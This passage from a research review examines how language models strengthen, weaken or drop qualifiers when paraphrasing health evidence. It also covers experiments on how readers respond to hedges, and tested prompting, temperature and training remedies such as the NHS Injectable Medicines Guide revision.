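The researchers did not train language models with these reward models, so the effect on what users read is an inference. In addition, the hedge they used expresses the speaker's own doubt, while "the trials suggest" conveys doubt that comes from the source. A reward model that could compare the text with its source might score that kind of hedge differently.

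Training can also push models toward hedging, depending on the examples. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and more hedged. The correlation between the reward model's preferences and the amount of hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

Some developers penalize hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a way to train image-captioning models. The researchers worried that a model could raise its score by hedging everything, so they multiplied the reward by e^(−0.1) for each hedge above an allowance that grew with the caption's length. Five extra hedges cut the reward to about 61% of its original value. Their list of hedges includes "probably", which is also Cochrane's standard word for moderate certainty. If developers used such a rule to train a model on health summaries, it could penalize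 the model for faithfully keeping the source's qualifiers.

Researchers also blame preference training for weakened claims. Zahraei and colleagues studied summaries and DPO, a form of preference training, but their results do not show whether DPO makes a model delete hedges from claims it accepts.

Belem and colleagues treat preference training as only a possible cause of the inflation they measured, because the earlier studies of certainty did not examine rewriting. A direct test would be fairly simple, at least for models whose developers release the intermediate versions: researchers could give the same hedged sentences to versions of one model from before and after preference training and compare the rewrites.

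### Sources that already overstate

A model can copy an abstract's certainty exactly and still overstate the evidence, because authors sometimes state their results more firmly in the abstract than in the rest of the paper. Models often have only the abstract, because many full articles are behind paywalls.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) compared how strongly authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion of articles from eight MDPI journals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B read each full article, identified the main result and rated the strength of the claim in each section from 1 to 10. This gave ratings for about 14,100 articles with all three sections.

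In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. In *Healthcare*, the journal closest to public health, the claim was strongest in the abstract.

One model gave all the ratings, and nobody compared them with human judgments. Thelwall argues that this is acceptable because the question is how a model would read the text. But the study did not have a model write summaries from abstracts, so it did not test the prediction that such summaries would be too confident.

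The result can be true even if, as Grawitch says, authors generalize further in their discussion sections than in their abstracts. A discussion can apply a finding to more people while expressing more doubt about it. Grawitch was also describing leading medical journals, which Thelwall did not study.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) provides more direct evidence that models pass on a source's overstatement. It examined spin (wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are) in abstracts about cancer treatments. Models could identify spin when asked, but they still carried it over into simplified versions of the abstracts. Spin also influenced the models' interpretation of the results more than it influenced clinicians' and medical researchers'.

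This problem also occurs in public health guidance. The USPSTF's one-sentence announcement about aspirin left out the bleeding exception. A model given only the announcement could summarize it faithfully and still omit the exception.

### Whether models can tell how strong the evidence is

Another possible explanation is that models hold information about the strength of evidence but fail to express it. Tayebi Arasteh (June 2026) tested this in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, using 22 open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

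The study used 20,611 short medical claims, each with an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. The claims came from four sources:

- 19,870 findings from single trials, which a database had scored automatically for risk of bias
- 395 once-standard medical practices that a trial later overturned
- 224 findings from the Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US panel on community health programs
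- 122 USPSTF recommendations, reworded so that the text did not reveal the grade.

Tayebi Arasteh used a linear probe to look for information inside a model. Each layer of a model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers. The probe is a simple program that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict the grade. The weights come from examples with known grades, and the model itself does not change. If the probe predicts the grades of new claims, the numbers must contain some information related to those grades.

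The probe was trained on 14,425 claims and predicted the grades of 3,093 others. Its median AUROC across the 22 models was 71.8. AUROC is the percent chance that a classifier ranks a random claim with a given grade above a random claim without it. The figure here is averaged over the four grades. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect.

Tayebi Arasteh then asked the models to grade the same claims in words. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave unusable answers, because they mostly ignored the required format or chose one grade nearly every time. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. With eight graded examples in the prompt, the median was 21.8%, while the probe was right about 47% of the time.

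That comparison makes the probe look better than it was. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time. The probe was also trained on thousands of graded claims, while the models were given at most eight.

The correlation between predicted and true grades is a fairer comparison. Its median was 0.34 for the probe, −0.03 for the models' stated grades without examples, and 0.08 for their stated grades with examples. The probe therefore picked up information about the true grades that the models' answers did not convey.

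### What the probe was reading

Tayebi Arasteh calls this signal largely lexical, meaning it comes mostly from the words in the claims. A standard text classifier that used no language model predicted the grades better than the probe did on any of the 22 models. The classifier counted words and strings of letters and gave more weight to the distinctive ones.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text classifier using word counts | 78.9 |
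| Probe, median of 22 models | 71.8 |
| Probe, within a single source of claims | 59.9 |
| Probe, on medical topics absent from its training | 58.0 |
| Probe, on a grading system absent from its training | 52.0 |

Adding the models' internal numbers to the word-based predictions did not improve the result for any model. After controlling for the word-based predictions, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true grades fell to 0.11, which was not significant for any model.

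The probe scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier that used only the claim's length, its share of hedges and how common its words were, so the signal was more than a count of hedges. But it did not carry over to new grading systems. When trained on two of the three, the probe performed at chance on the third.

Part of the problem may be that the systems measure different things. The study converted both D and I grades from the USPSTF to "very low" evidence, although a D grade requires at least moderate certainty. A probe that correctly detected strong evidence against a service would therefore have scored lower. The trial database scored the risk of bias in individual studies, whereas the USPSTF weighs all the research on a question.

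The results therefore give little support to the claim that models "know" how strong the evidence is. Suppose the claims in a set that mention surgery usually have weak evidence and those that mention vaccines usually have strong evidence. A probe of the model's internal numbers could then predict many of the evidence grades from the topic alone, but only because those numbers represent the words of the claim.

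Two other results support the same conclusion. The probe worked best on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, although one would expect larger models to know more about medical evidence. Tayebi Arasteh also shifted the internal numbers of six models in the direction the probe associated with evidence strength, but this changed the certainty the models expressed no more reliably than a shift in a random direction did.

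The finding that models' stated grades were at chance level may not apply to the strongest current models. In Johnson and Gaissmaier's study, GPT-5.5 gave the correct USPSTF letter for 94.4% of the recommendations. That task was easier in one respect, because the USPSTF publishes its grades and a model can learn them in training, while few texts grade a single obscure trial.

Grading a bare claim also takes knowledge that rewriting a hedged one does not. A model can keep the "may" in "may reduce falls" without knowing anything about the trials behind the claim. If an earlier summary had removed the word, the model would need to know about those trials to restore it, and the open models in this study showed little sign of that knowledge.

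## What readers do with a missing or added qualifier

A dropped "may" matters only if readers would have noticed it and acted on it. Experiments mostly find that readers don't ignore qualifiers and aren't put off by doubt, contrary to what writers who leave qualifiers out often assume. However, vague statements of doubt do lower trust, and people are less willing to share heavily hedged claims. Nearly all of these experiments measured ratings or intentions, not what people did.

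### How laypeople, scientists and models read a generic

Readers have to decide how widely a generic such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" applies. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how 192 laypeople, 240 experts and two models interpreted such generics. The laypeople had at most an undergraduate degree, and most of the experts were psychologists (136) or biomedical researchers (65). The researchers collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and treated each response as one participant.

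The study used 18 one-sentence research findings. Some participants saw a given finding as a generic, some in the past tense, and others with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). They rated from 1 to 5 how broadly it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers called this last rating "impact". The table shows how far each group's ratings were from laypeople's.

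| Group | How broadly it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Scientists in the relevant fields were the most cautious, and the models were the least cautious. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. This suggests that knowledge of the field matters more than an advanced degree, but there were only 39 of these experts.

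The figures are probably averages over all three wordings, although Peters and colleagues present them as gaps for generics. The psychologists' gap varied a lot with the wording, so figures for generics alone would probably differ from those in a simpler analysis that assumed the same gap for every wording. The two sets of figures are almost identical. If the figures are averages, psychologists rated generics only about 0.1 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.4 points narrower. For findings in the past tense, the gap was about 0.6 points for both groups.

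The past tense therefore does little to stop the public from overgeneralizing a finding. Scientists tend to read "statins reduced heart attacks" as a report on the people in a study, while laypeople still apply it quite widely. Some of the tense changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overgeneralization may affect lay readers' interpretations less than scientists'.

Across all participants, hedges made findings seem 0.30 points narrower and 0.14 points less credible than generics did. When the researchers asked which wording best reports a significant finding of medium size, 64% of the people who chose one preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, and wrote in one response that hedging with "might" can "dilute the message". Many people also disliked "might", and one complained that a writer "doesn't need any study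 at all" to say it.

ChatGPT-5's preference fits the broad summaries that other researchers have measured, but a rating does not show how a model would rewrite a text. High ratings can also be justified. DeepSeek often defended its ratings by citing related research, which laypeople may not have known about. Of the 192 laypeople, 179 had a bachelor's degree, so the study provides little evidence about readers with less education.

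### Caveats lower perceived confidence, not interest

A whole sentence of caution is easier to notice than a single word. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave people short science stories in three versions. One had no caveat, one ended by saying that more research was needed, and one also gave a specific reason for caution. In a story about testosterone and empathy, for example, the reason was that the test was simple and missed some parts of mind reading.

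The general caveat lowered readers' estimates of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the specific one lowered them by about 19. Both effects are large by convention, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by the spread of people's answers) of 0.90 and 1.18, where 0.8 counts as large. Interest in the stories changed by less than half a point. Other readers rated how easy the stories were to understand, averaging 82 without a caveat and 81 with either kind.

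The caveats were hard to miss in this design because they came last, immediately before the question. In a later experiment with complete press releases, the effect on perceived confidence was much smaller (*d* = 0.36). The question was about the researchers' confidence, so the answers do not show whether readers themselves believed the claim less.

In one of the experiments, the stories announced a limitation and then gave an irrelevant detail, such as extra activity in a part of the brain. Perceived confidence still fell by about 6 points. Readers evidently respond partly to the announcement of a caveat, whatever follows it. A model that adds the same vague warning to every answer could therefore make firm advice seem doubtful.

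### Ranges, words and trust

A claim can also include uncertainty in its own wording, as a range of numbers or a phrase. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested both in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first experiment, some participants read that an official report put UK unemployment at 1,484,000. Some of them also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

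The researchers pooled the four experiments and compared each format with giving the figure alone.

| How the text expressed doubt | Trust in the number (*d*) | Trust in the source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Readers can see from a range how far off the figure could be, but they have to guess when the wording is "somewhat higher or lower". That may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because in the second experiment verbal statements lowered trust more than ranges did, and the gap did not differ significantly between "slightly" and "a lot" higher or lower.

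van der Bles and colleagues found that adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure had almost no effect on how uncertain it seemed and did not lower trust. If readers also pass over "probably", Cochrane's standard word for moderate certainty, then keeping it in a paraphrase would protect them less than a count of preserved hedges implies. But the researchers did not test "probably" or "may", and none of their topics was about health.

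They also ran an experiment on the live *BBC News* website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. A range made the unemployment rate seem slightly less certain (*d* = 0.19) but did not lower trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar result for health statistics in a survey experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. A range around COVID-19 figures may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source.

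Readers disagreed somewhat, which these averages don't show. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in a group of earlier studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information. More educated women generally wanted patients to see it.

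### What happens when the evidence grade is missing

The closest test of a dropped qualifier concerned eye protection against COVID-19. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed US adults an infographic that put the chance of infection or transmission at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. The original, from *The Lancet*, rated the certainty of this evidence as low. In the second of two experiments, 1,191 people each saw one version of the infographic, with the evidence labelled low quality, labelled high quality or left unlabelled. The table gives their average ratings on seven-point scales.

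| Label | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Likelihood of wearing eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

People who see no quality label seem to assume the evidence is fairly good. Their ratings of trust and effectiveness did not differ significantly from those of the "high quality" group, but were only about two-thirds of the way up from the "low" group's ratings to the "high" group's. The researchers' conclusion that people respond to unlabeled evidence as if it were of high quality is therefore a little too strong.

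The label had less effect on what people planned to do. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. In the first experiment, with 949 people, those who saw "low" were somewhat less likely than those who saw "high" to say they would wear eye protection (*d* = 0.18).

Lower trust was arguably the right response here, because the evidence was weak. But an agency might still want people to take a cheap precaution while research continues, and the label makes that harder. Schneider and colleagues regard this as an ethical dilemma for public health communicators. A model that drops the words "low certainty" resolves the dilemma in favor of persuasion, even though the agency didn't make that choice.

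### Candid advice about vaccines

Being open about uncertainty could do more damage when an agency has firm advice to give. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested this in April 2021 with UK adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One text, adapted from a National Health Service web page, encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The other presented vaccination as a choice, gave trial results and the frequency of side effects, and said nobody knew how long immunity would last.

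Trust in the information averaged 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, a difference that could be due to chance. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ significantly either. People who had doubted the vaccines beforehand trusted the balanced text more. Only those with the most favorable views, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

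The balanced text differed in many ways, so we can't attribute the result to its statements of uncertainty alone. It was also nearly twice as long, at 542 words against 289, and people found it slightly more effort to read. In a second experiment, on building a nuclear power station, readers trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive text expressed more support for the power station.

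### Evidence that hedging reduces sharing

The best evidence against hedging comes from social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score the certainty of more than 2 million tweets about research (*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*). When the same user posted a tweet that was one standard deviation more uncertain, it got about 4% fewer retweets. Users whose tweets were, on average, one standard deviation more uncertain than other users' tweets got about 10% fewer retweets.

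Uncertain tweets may differ from certain ones in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had ChatGPT rewrite each of ten tweets in a certain and an uncertain version, and 292 people each read five certain and five uncertain tweets. The uncertain versions lowered trust (*d* = 0.39) and willingness to share (*d* = 0.22). People also expected their followers to find the uncertain tweets less useful and less interesting.

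The effect on sharing appeared both in ordinary use and under random assignment, which makes it hard to dismiss. But the experiment compared exaggeration with heavy hedging. One original tweet said that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids from protein. The certain version said the study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption, and the uncertain version said the probiotic "might potentially enhance" it. Neither version is a faithful paraphrase, so the experiment cannot show how much a plain "may" would reduce sharing.

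Bott and colleagues found that caveats did not reduce interest, perhaps because people had already read the story before reaching them, whereas a hedge in a tweet weakens the claim itself. If the evidence for a probiotic is thin, the public may be better off when fewer people share the claim. Reduced sharing is more clearly harmful when someone adds needless hedges to sound advice.

Readers' reactions also depend on the kind of doubt. Gustafson and Rice, in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 experimental studies and found that most of the negative effects came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists. A model that softens settled advice into "experts have different views" would be adding the kind of doubt that produced most of those effects, and the claim that experts disagree would be false.

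### Confident text from a model

Readers may treat a model's hedges differently from a journalist's or a statistician's. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is discouraging for health summaries because the hedges in official guidance are nearly always impersonal.

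In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated accuracy less when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was. Both studies used questions with known answers, so they show how people rely on a model's answers, not how they read a paraphrase of official advice.

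Readers cannot count on recognizing a model's text so that they can check it more carefully. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with machine-learning expertise judged research abstracts written by a person, written by a model, or drafted by a person and edited by a model. Those who had to guess the source did no better than chance, and they recognized only 3 of 33 fully model-written abstracts.

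When the researchers told readers who had written each abstract, trust averaged 0.83 for the edited versions, 0.78 for the human ones and 0.54 for the model's own, on a scale from −2 to 2. Readers who saw all three versions side by side, also knowing their origins, strongly preferred the edited one. The abstracts were about machine learning, and nobody checked whether the edits had changed any claims. The result shows that people can like a model's edits, but not that they would notice a missing condition in health advice.

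Even accurate text may not lead to good decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios to work through with either a model or any source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than those who chose their own source.

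### From wording to a health decision

No published study appears to have traced a decision about someone's health to a qualifier that a model dropped. The nearest evidence concerns text written by people. Bott and colleagues cite research in which more patients stopped taking statins, against medical advice, after media coverage of the side effects. This does not show that a missing caveat caused the change, because patients may have reacted to the side effects themselves.

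*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes another trial, which compared two sets of instructions for a COVID-19 home test. Among people who got the instructions authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration, 33% failed to quarantine when they should have, compared with 14% of those who got instructions that researchers had rewritten and tested on readers. Wording and layout can change health decisions, but the two versions differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of one qualifier.

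Researchers could test the effect of a single qualifier by giving people the same advice with and without one condition, then asking what they would do. The condition would need to apply to some of the participants. Someone without an ulcer is not harmed when a paraphrase of aspirin advice drops the bleeding exception, so an average over all readers could hide serious harm to a few.

### An inflated claim or a deflated one

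Until such studies exist, the harms have to be estimated from the advice itself. The table compares the USPSTF's advice on aspirin with the firm recommendation that children get two doses of measles vaccine. The paraphrases are invented.

| Advice | Inflated or broadened | Deflated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack | "Take aspirin every day to protect your heart." People with little to gain, or with a past ulcer, take on a risk of bleeding. | "Ask whether aspirin is right for you." Some people over 60 start taking it, although the panel advises against it. |
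| Measles vaccine | "Everyone should have the vaccine." Someone who is pregnant or has a severely weakened immune system might ask for it, although they should not have it. | "The vaccine may be worth discussing." Some parents delay or skip it. |

For aspirin, the inflated version is probably worse. Suppose 1,000 healthy people in their early forties start taking it because a paraphrase left out the 10% threshold. If 20 of them would otherwise have had a heart attack and five a major bleed, aspirin prevents only two or three of the heart attacks and causes about three more bleeds. The deflated version can also lead to bleeding, but readers who follow it see a doctor first.

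For the measles vaccine, the weakened version is worse, because a child who misses the vaccine has almost no protection and can infect others, including babies too young to be vaccinated. Measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people need to be immune to prevent outbreaks. In a town where 96% of children are vaccinated, a vague paraphrase that deterred only 3% of those families would reduce coverage to about 93%. Kerr and colleagues found no drop in vaccination intentions after people read a balanced text, but that text included trial results, while "may be worth discussing" gives readers no evidence to consider.

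The inflated vaccine claim is less dangerous than it looks, because the nurse should ask about pregnancy and immune problems before giving the injection. But nobody asks about ulcers when a person buys aspirin at a supermarket, and a parent who never books an appointment may not speak to a nurse at all.

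## What keeps qualifiers in place

No tested remedy keeps every qualifier. Asking a model to preserve the source's level of certainty helps somewhat, but asking it only to be accurate can make the problem worse. Studies disagree on whether changing the temperature setting helps. Comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change a qualifier looks more promising, but hardly anyone has tested this on health text.

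### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. One asked only for a summary. Another told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, a phrase that had improved models' answers in earlier research. The third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts were already generalized.

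| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The paper subtracts the 20 abstracts that were already generalized when calculating overgeneralization rates, so it reports DeepSeek's rise as 26% to 67% and Claude's fall as 11% to 4%. Claude's improvement amounts to seven summaries and could be due to chance. Across all the models, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion by 1.90, with a plausible range of 1.11 to 3.26.

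Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that asking a model to avoid inaccuracies may backfire, like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation may be that the request does not specify what to preserve. "Statins reduce strokes" is not inaccurate in the ordinary sense, so a model could follow the instruction and still drop the dose, the patients and the past tense. The researchers recommend that developers have their systems request past-tense summaries, but they did not test that either.

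### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues added three sentences to their prompts, one after another: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average certainty distortion across their five main models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for rewrites in news style.

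Much of that gain did not depend on mentioning certainty, since distortion in the news task had already fallen to 47.3% before the researchers added the last sentence. That sentence mainly stopped models from strengthening claims more often than they weakened them.

| Of 100 paraphrases | Original prompt | All three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Surer than the source | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| Less sure than the source | 23.9 | 20.7 |
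| No change in certainty | 49.4 | 59.9 |

The errors in the last column nearly cancel out, but about 40 of the 100 paraphrases still changed the strength of the original claim. Suppose one paraphrase turns "may reduce falls" into "reduces falls" and another turns "prevents measles" into "may prevent measles". These errors leave no overall bias, but both readers get the wrong message. A developer who looked only at the ratio of inflation to deflation would conclude that the prompt had solved the problem.

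Many of the remaining changes are probably small, and some may be false alarms by the model judge. When Belem and colleagues counted only the news rewrites that the judge rated "clearly" more or less certain, the distortion rate under the original prompt ranged from 4.3% to 15.6% across models. Most models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

The two studies do not establish that specific instructions work and vague ones backfire. "Do not hallucinate" is about as vague as a request to avoid inaccuracies, but it did not backfire in the later study. The studies also used different measures, with one counting broad claims and the other counting changes in certainty. Only Llama 3.3 70B appeared in both, and the later study's results for prompts are averages that do not show how that model responded.

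Explicit instructions also fell short on clinical text. *Possible or Definite?* compared a plain prompt with one that told models to use only the source, add no diagnoses and keep hedged statements hedged. Under the plain prompt, the three models preserved the original level of doubt less than half the time and turned roughly two in five of the tracked statements into definite ones. The fuller prompt did not fully prevent these changes. The Cochrane trial in which ChatGPT-4o outscored human authors used a prompt that its researchers had revised repeatedly, which involves more than adding one sentence about certainty.

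### Why the temperature results conflict

Peters and Chin-Yee advise setting the temperature to 0 where possible. Their statistical model gives a coefficient of −1.432 for temperature 0 compared with 0.7. Raising *e* to that power converts it to an odds ratio:

e^(−1.432) ≈ 0.24

The odds of a generalized conclusion were therefore 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. For example, if half of the summaries at 0.7 had generalized conclusions, about 19% would have them at 0. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a reduction of roughly 50% to 88%.

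Belem and colleagues found instead that setting the temperature to 0 increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the extra changes made claims more certain.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Some of those tested in 2024 and 2025 | Five models, tested in 2026 |
| Task | Summarize whole abstracts | Paraphrase single findings or rewrite them as news |
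| Compared with temperature 0 | 0.7 | 1, limited to the likelier words |
| Measure | Generics, present tense and advice | Change in certainty |
| Scored by | People | A model judge |
| Result at temperature 0 | Fewer generalized conclusions | More distortion |

With so many differences, the results need not contradict each other. One possible explanation is that a low temperature makes a model stick to its usual wording. Temperature 0 would then help a model that usually reports a trial in the past tense, by removing the occasional "statins reduce strokes", but hurt one that usually writes "scientists have discovered", by removing the occasional "the findings suggest". To test this, researchers would have to run the same models on the same texts at several temperatures and score the outputs for both breadth and certainty.

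Neither result justifies a rule for health guidance. The setting also matters less for an agency that checks and publishes one version than for a chatbot that writes a new answer for every reader.

### Simplifying the NHS Injectable Medicines Guide

Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) ran the most complete test on real guidance in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*. They had GPT-4 revise the pages on 20 medicines in the Injectable Medicines Guide, an online National Health Service reference that nurses use to prepare and give injections.

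1. They converted each page to plain text with simple formatting marks.
2. They wrote prompts based on advice to the guide's authors, which came from earlier tests of how well users could find and understand the information.
3. The prompts told GPT-4 to make the text clearer without changing its content, and to proceed only if the new version scored above 0.9 for similarity in meaning.
4. They converted the revised text back into web pages.
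5. Three intensive care pharmacists separately compared the old and new versions, section by section. The researchers also checked the names of the medicines and the order in which they appeared.

The researchers included the similarity requirement as a safeguard. They knew GPT-4 could not calculate such a score, but hoped that mentioning one would make its edits more cautious. When they calculated the scores themselves afterwards, three of the 20 pages were below 0.9.

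The names and order of the medicines survived intact, but other content did not. The pages had 153 sections in all.

| Problem | Sections where at least one pharmacist found it | Sections where all three did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30 (20%) | 8 |
| Addition | 7 (5%) | 0 |
| Changed meaning | 18 (12%) | 0 |

Some errors were plain and dangerous, such as "hypotension" (low blood pressure) becoming "hypertension" (high blood pressure). Others were lost qualifiers that made a possible side effect sound probable or a safety warning sound milder. GPT-4 occasionally left out a whole section.

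Some of the omissions resulted from a mistaken instruction. The researchers had misread the earlier recommendations, so they told GPT-4 to remove information about the size of infusion bags. Six of the 12 comments about omissions in the dilution sections concerned bag volume.

Jones and colleagues recommend that future systems calculate the similarity score in separate software and reject or rerun any page that scores too low. Their own results suggest this would not be enough. The page on amiodarone, a heart medicine, scored 0.95, among the highest, yet it was one of the four pages where the problems were concentrated. The page on levetiracetam, for epilepsy, scored 0.92, and no pharmacist found anything wrong with it. A score for a whole page barely changes when two letters change in "hypotension". The problem is better suited to their other proposal, a program that checks for particular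 facts, such as whether every medicine is present and in the right order.

The gain in readability was small. By one standard formula, readers needed 12.3 years of education for the original pages, 12.0 for GPT-4's versions and 11.8 for versions the guide's authors had revised by hand. The pharmacists found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 26 of 60 ratings and the original easier in 11. Nobody checked the hand-revised pages for omissions, so the study cannot show whether people would have lost fewer qualifiers than GPT-4 did. It also used an older model and guidance written for clinicians.

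### Wording that survives compression

The source's own layout may affect which qualifiers survive. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, studied the memory systems of AI agents, which shorten notes to save space. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms that differed only in where they stated the source and the certainty. These examples are invented:

> Vitamin D prevents falls (per one small trial; unconfirmed).

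> CLAIM: Vitamin D prevents falls. SOURCE: one small trial. CERTAINTY: unconfirmed.

A model then compressed each note and seven others into 25 words in total, or 12 in a harder version. In a separate step, the same model saw only the compressed text and judged whether the claim appeared as established fact, appeared with its qualification or was missing.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
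|---|---|---|
| Qualification survived from labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Qualification survived from brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |

Kwon then wrote 60 more claims and published a prediction before running the test. He found almost the same gap on Haiku, 28.6% against 13.1%.

Further tests separated the effects of labels, brackets and length. Labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 percentage points. Lengthening the note without making the qualification clearer helped neither. Stating the qualification in a full sentence, instead of a clause outside brackets, added 12.5 points on Haiku and almost nothing on Sonnet, so the best wording depends partly on the model. Kwon detected no overall difference between labelled fields and full sentences, but a program can check labelled fields more easily.

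In a small pilot, Kwon also had a model restore missing qualifications to the notes before they were compressed. The model did so in eight of ten notes, but this changed none of the final results, perhaps because the next summary removed the qualifications again.

For a health agency, this suggests giving the bleeding exception its own line, such as "Do not start aspirin if you are at raised risk of bleeding", rather than putting it in a longer sentence. This is a guess from indirect evidence, since none of the claims in Kwon's study was health advice. Kwon also worked alone, wrote all the notes, tested two models from one company and found only a small effect under looser limits. GPT-4 omitted whole headed sections from the injectable medicines pages, so labelling a qualifier does not guarantee that a model will keep it.

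### Matching hedges to the model's own confidence

Developers can also train models to hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. The method splits each answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step in their experiments because nearly all the answers contained a single claim.
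3. For each claim, it calculates the model's confidence as 1 minus the share of the other answers that contradict the claim.
4. It looks up a hedge for that level of confidence. From 0.55 to 0.70 the hedge is "likely", for example, and above 0.90 it is "certain".
5. Another model works the hedge into the answer, and the original model trains on the results.

If three of the other nine answers contradict a claim, confidence is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67, and the model learns to say "It is likely that". The researchers scored each answer by how closely its wording matched this confidence:

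faithfulness = 1 − |certainty expressed − confidence|

The score is an average over different levels of confidence, where 1 means the hedges match confidence perfectly and about 0.5 means they are unrelated to it. On a set of hard trivia questions, OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when prompted to hedge and 0.78 after training. Its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

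This is an improvement for someone who asks a chatbot a question, but paraphrase is a different problem. This method bases its hedges on how consistently the model answers, whereas a Cochrane summary bases them on the trials. Suppose a review says that vitamin D "may reduce" falls because the evidence is weak. If the model was trained on many confident articles on the subject, all ten of its answers might say that vitamin D reduces falls. Its confidence would be 1, and it would learn to write "It is certain that vitamin D reduces falls".

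Giving the model the review would not fully solve the problem. Ten summaries of the aspirin statement could all omit the bleeding exception without contradicting one another, so the method would treat them as certain. Eikema and colleagues note that a model can still give wrong answers confidently after this training, and that they have not tested summaries containing several claims.

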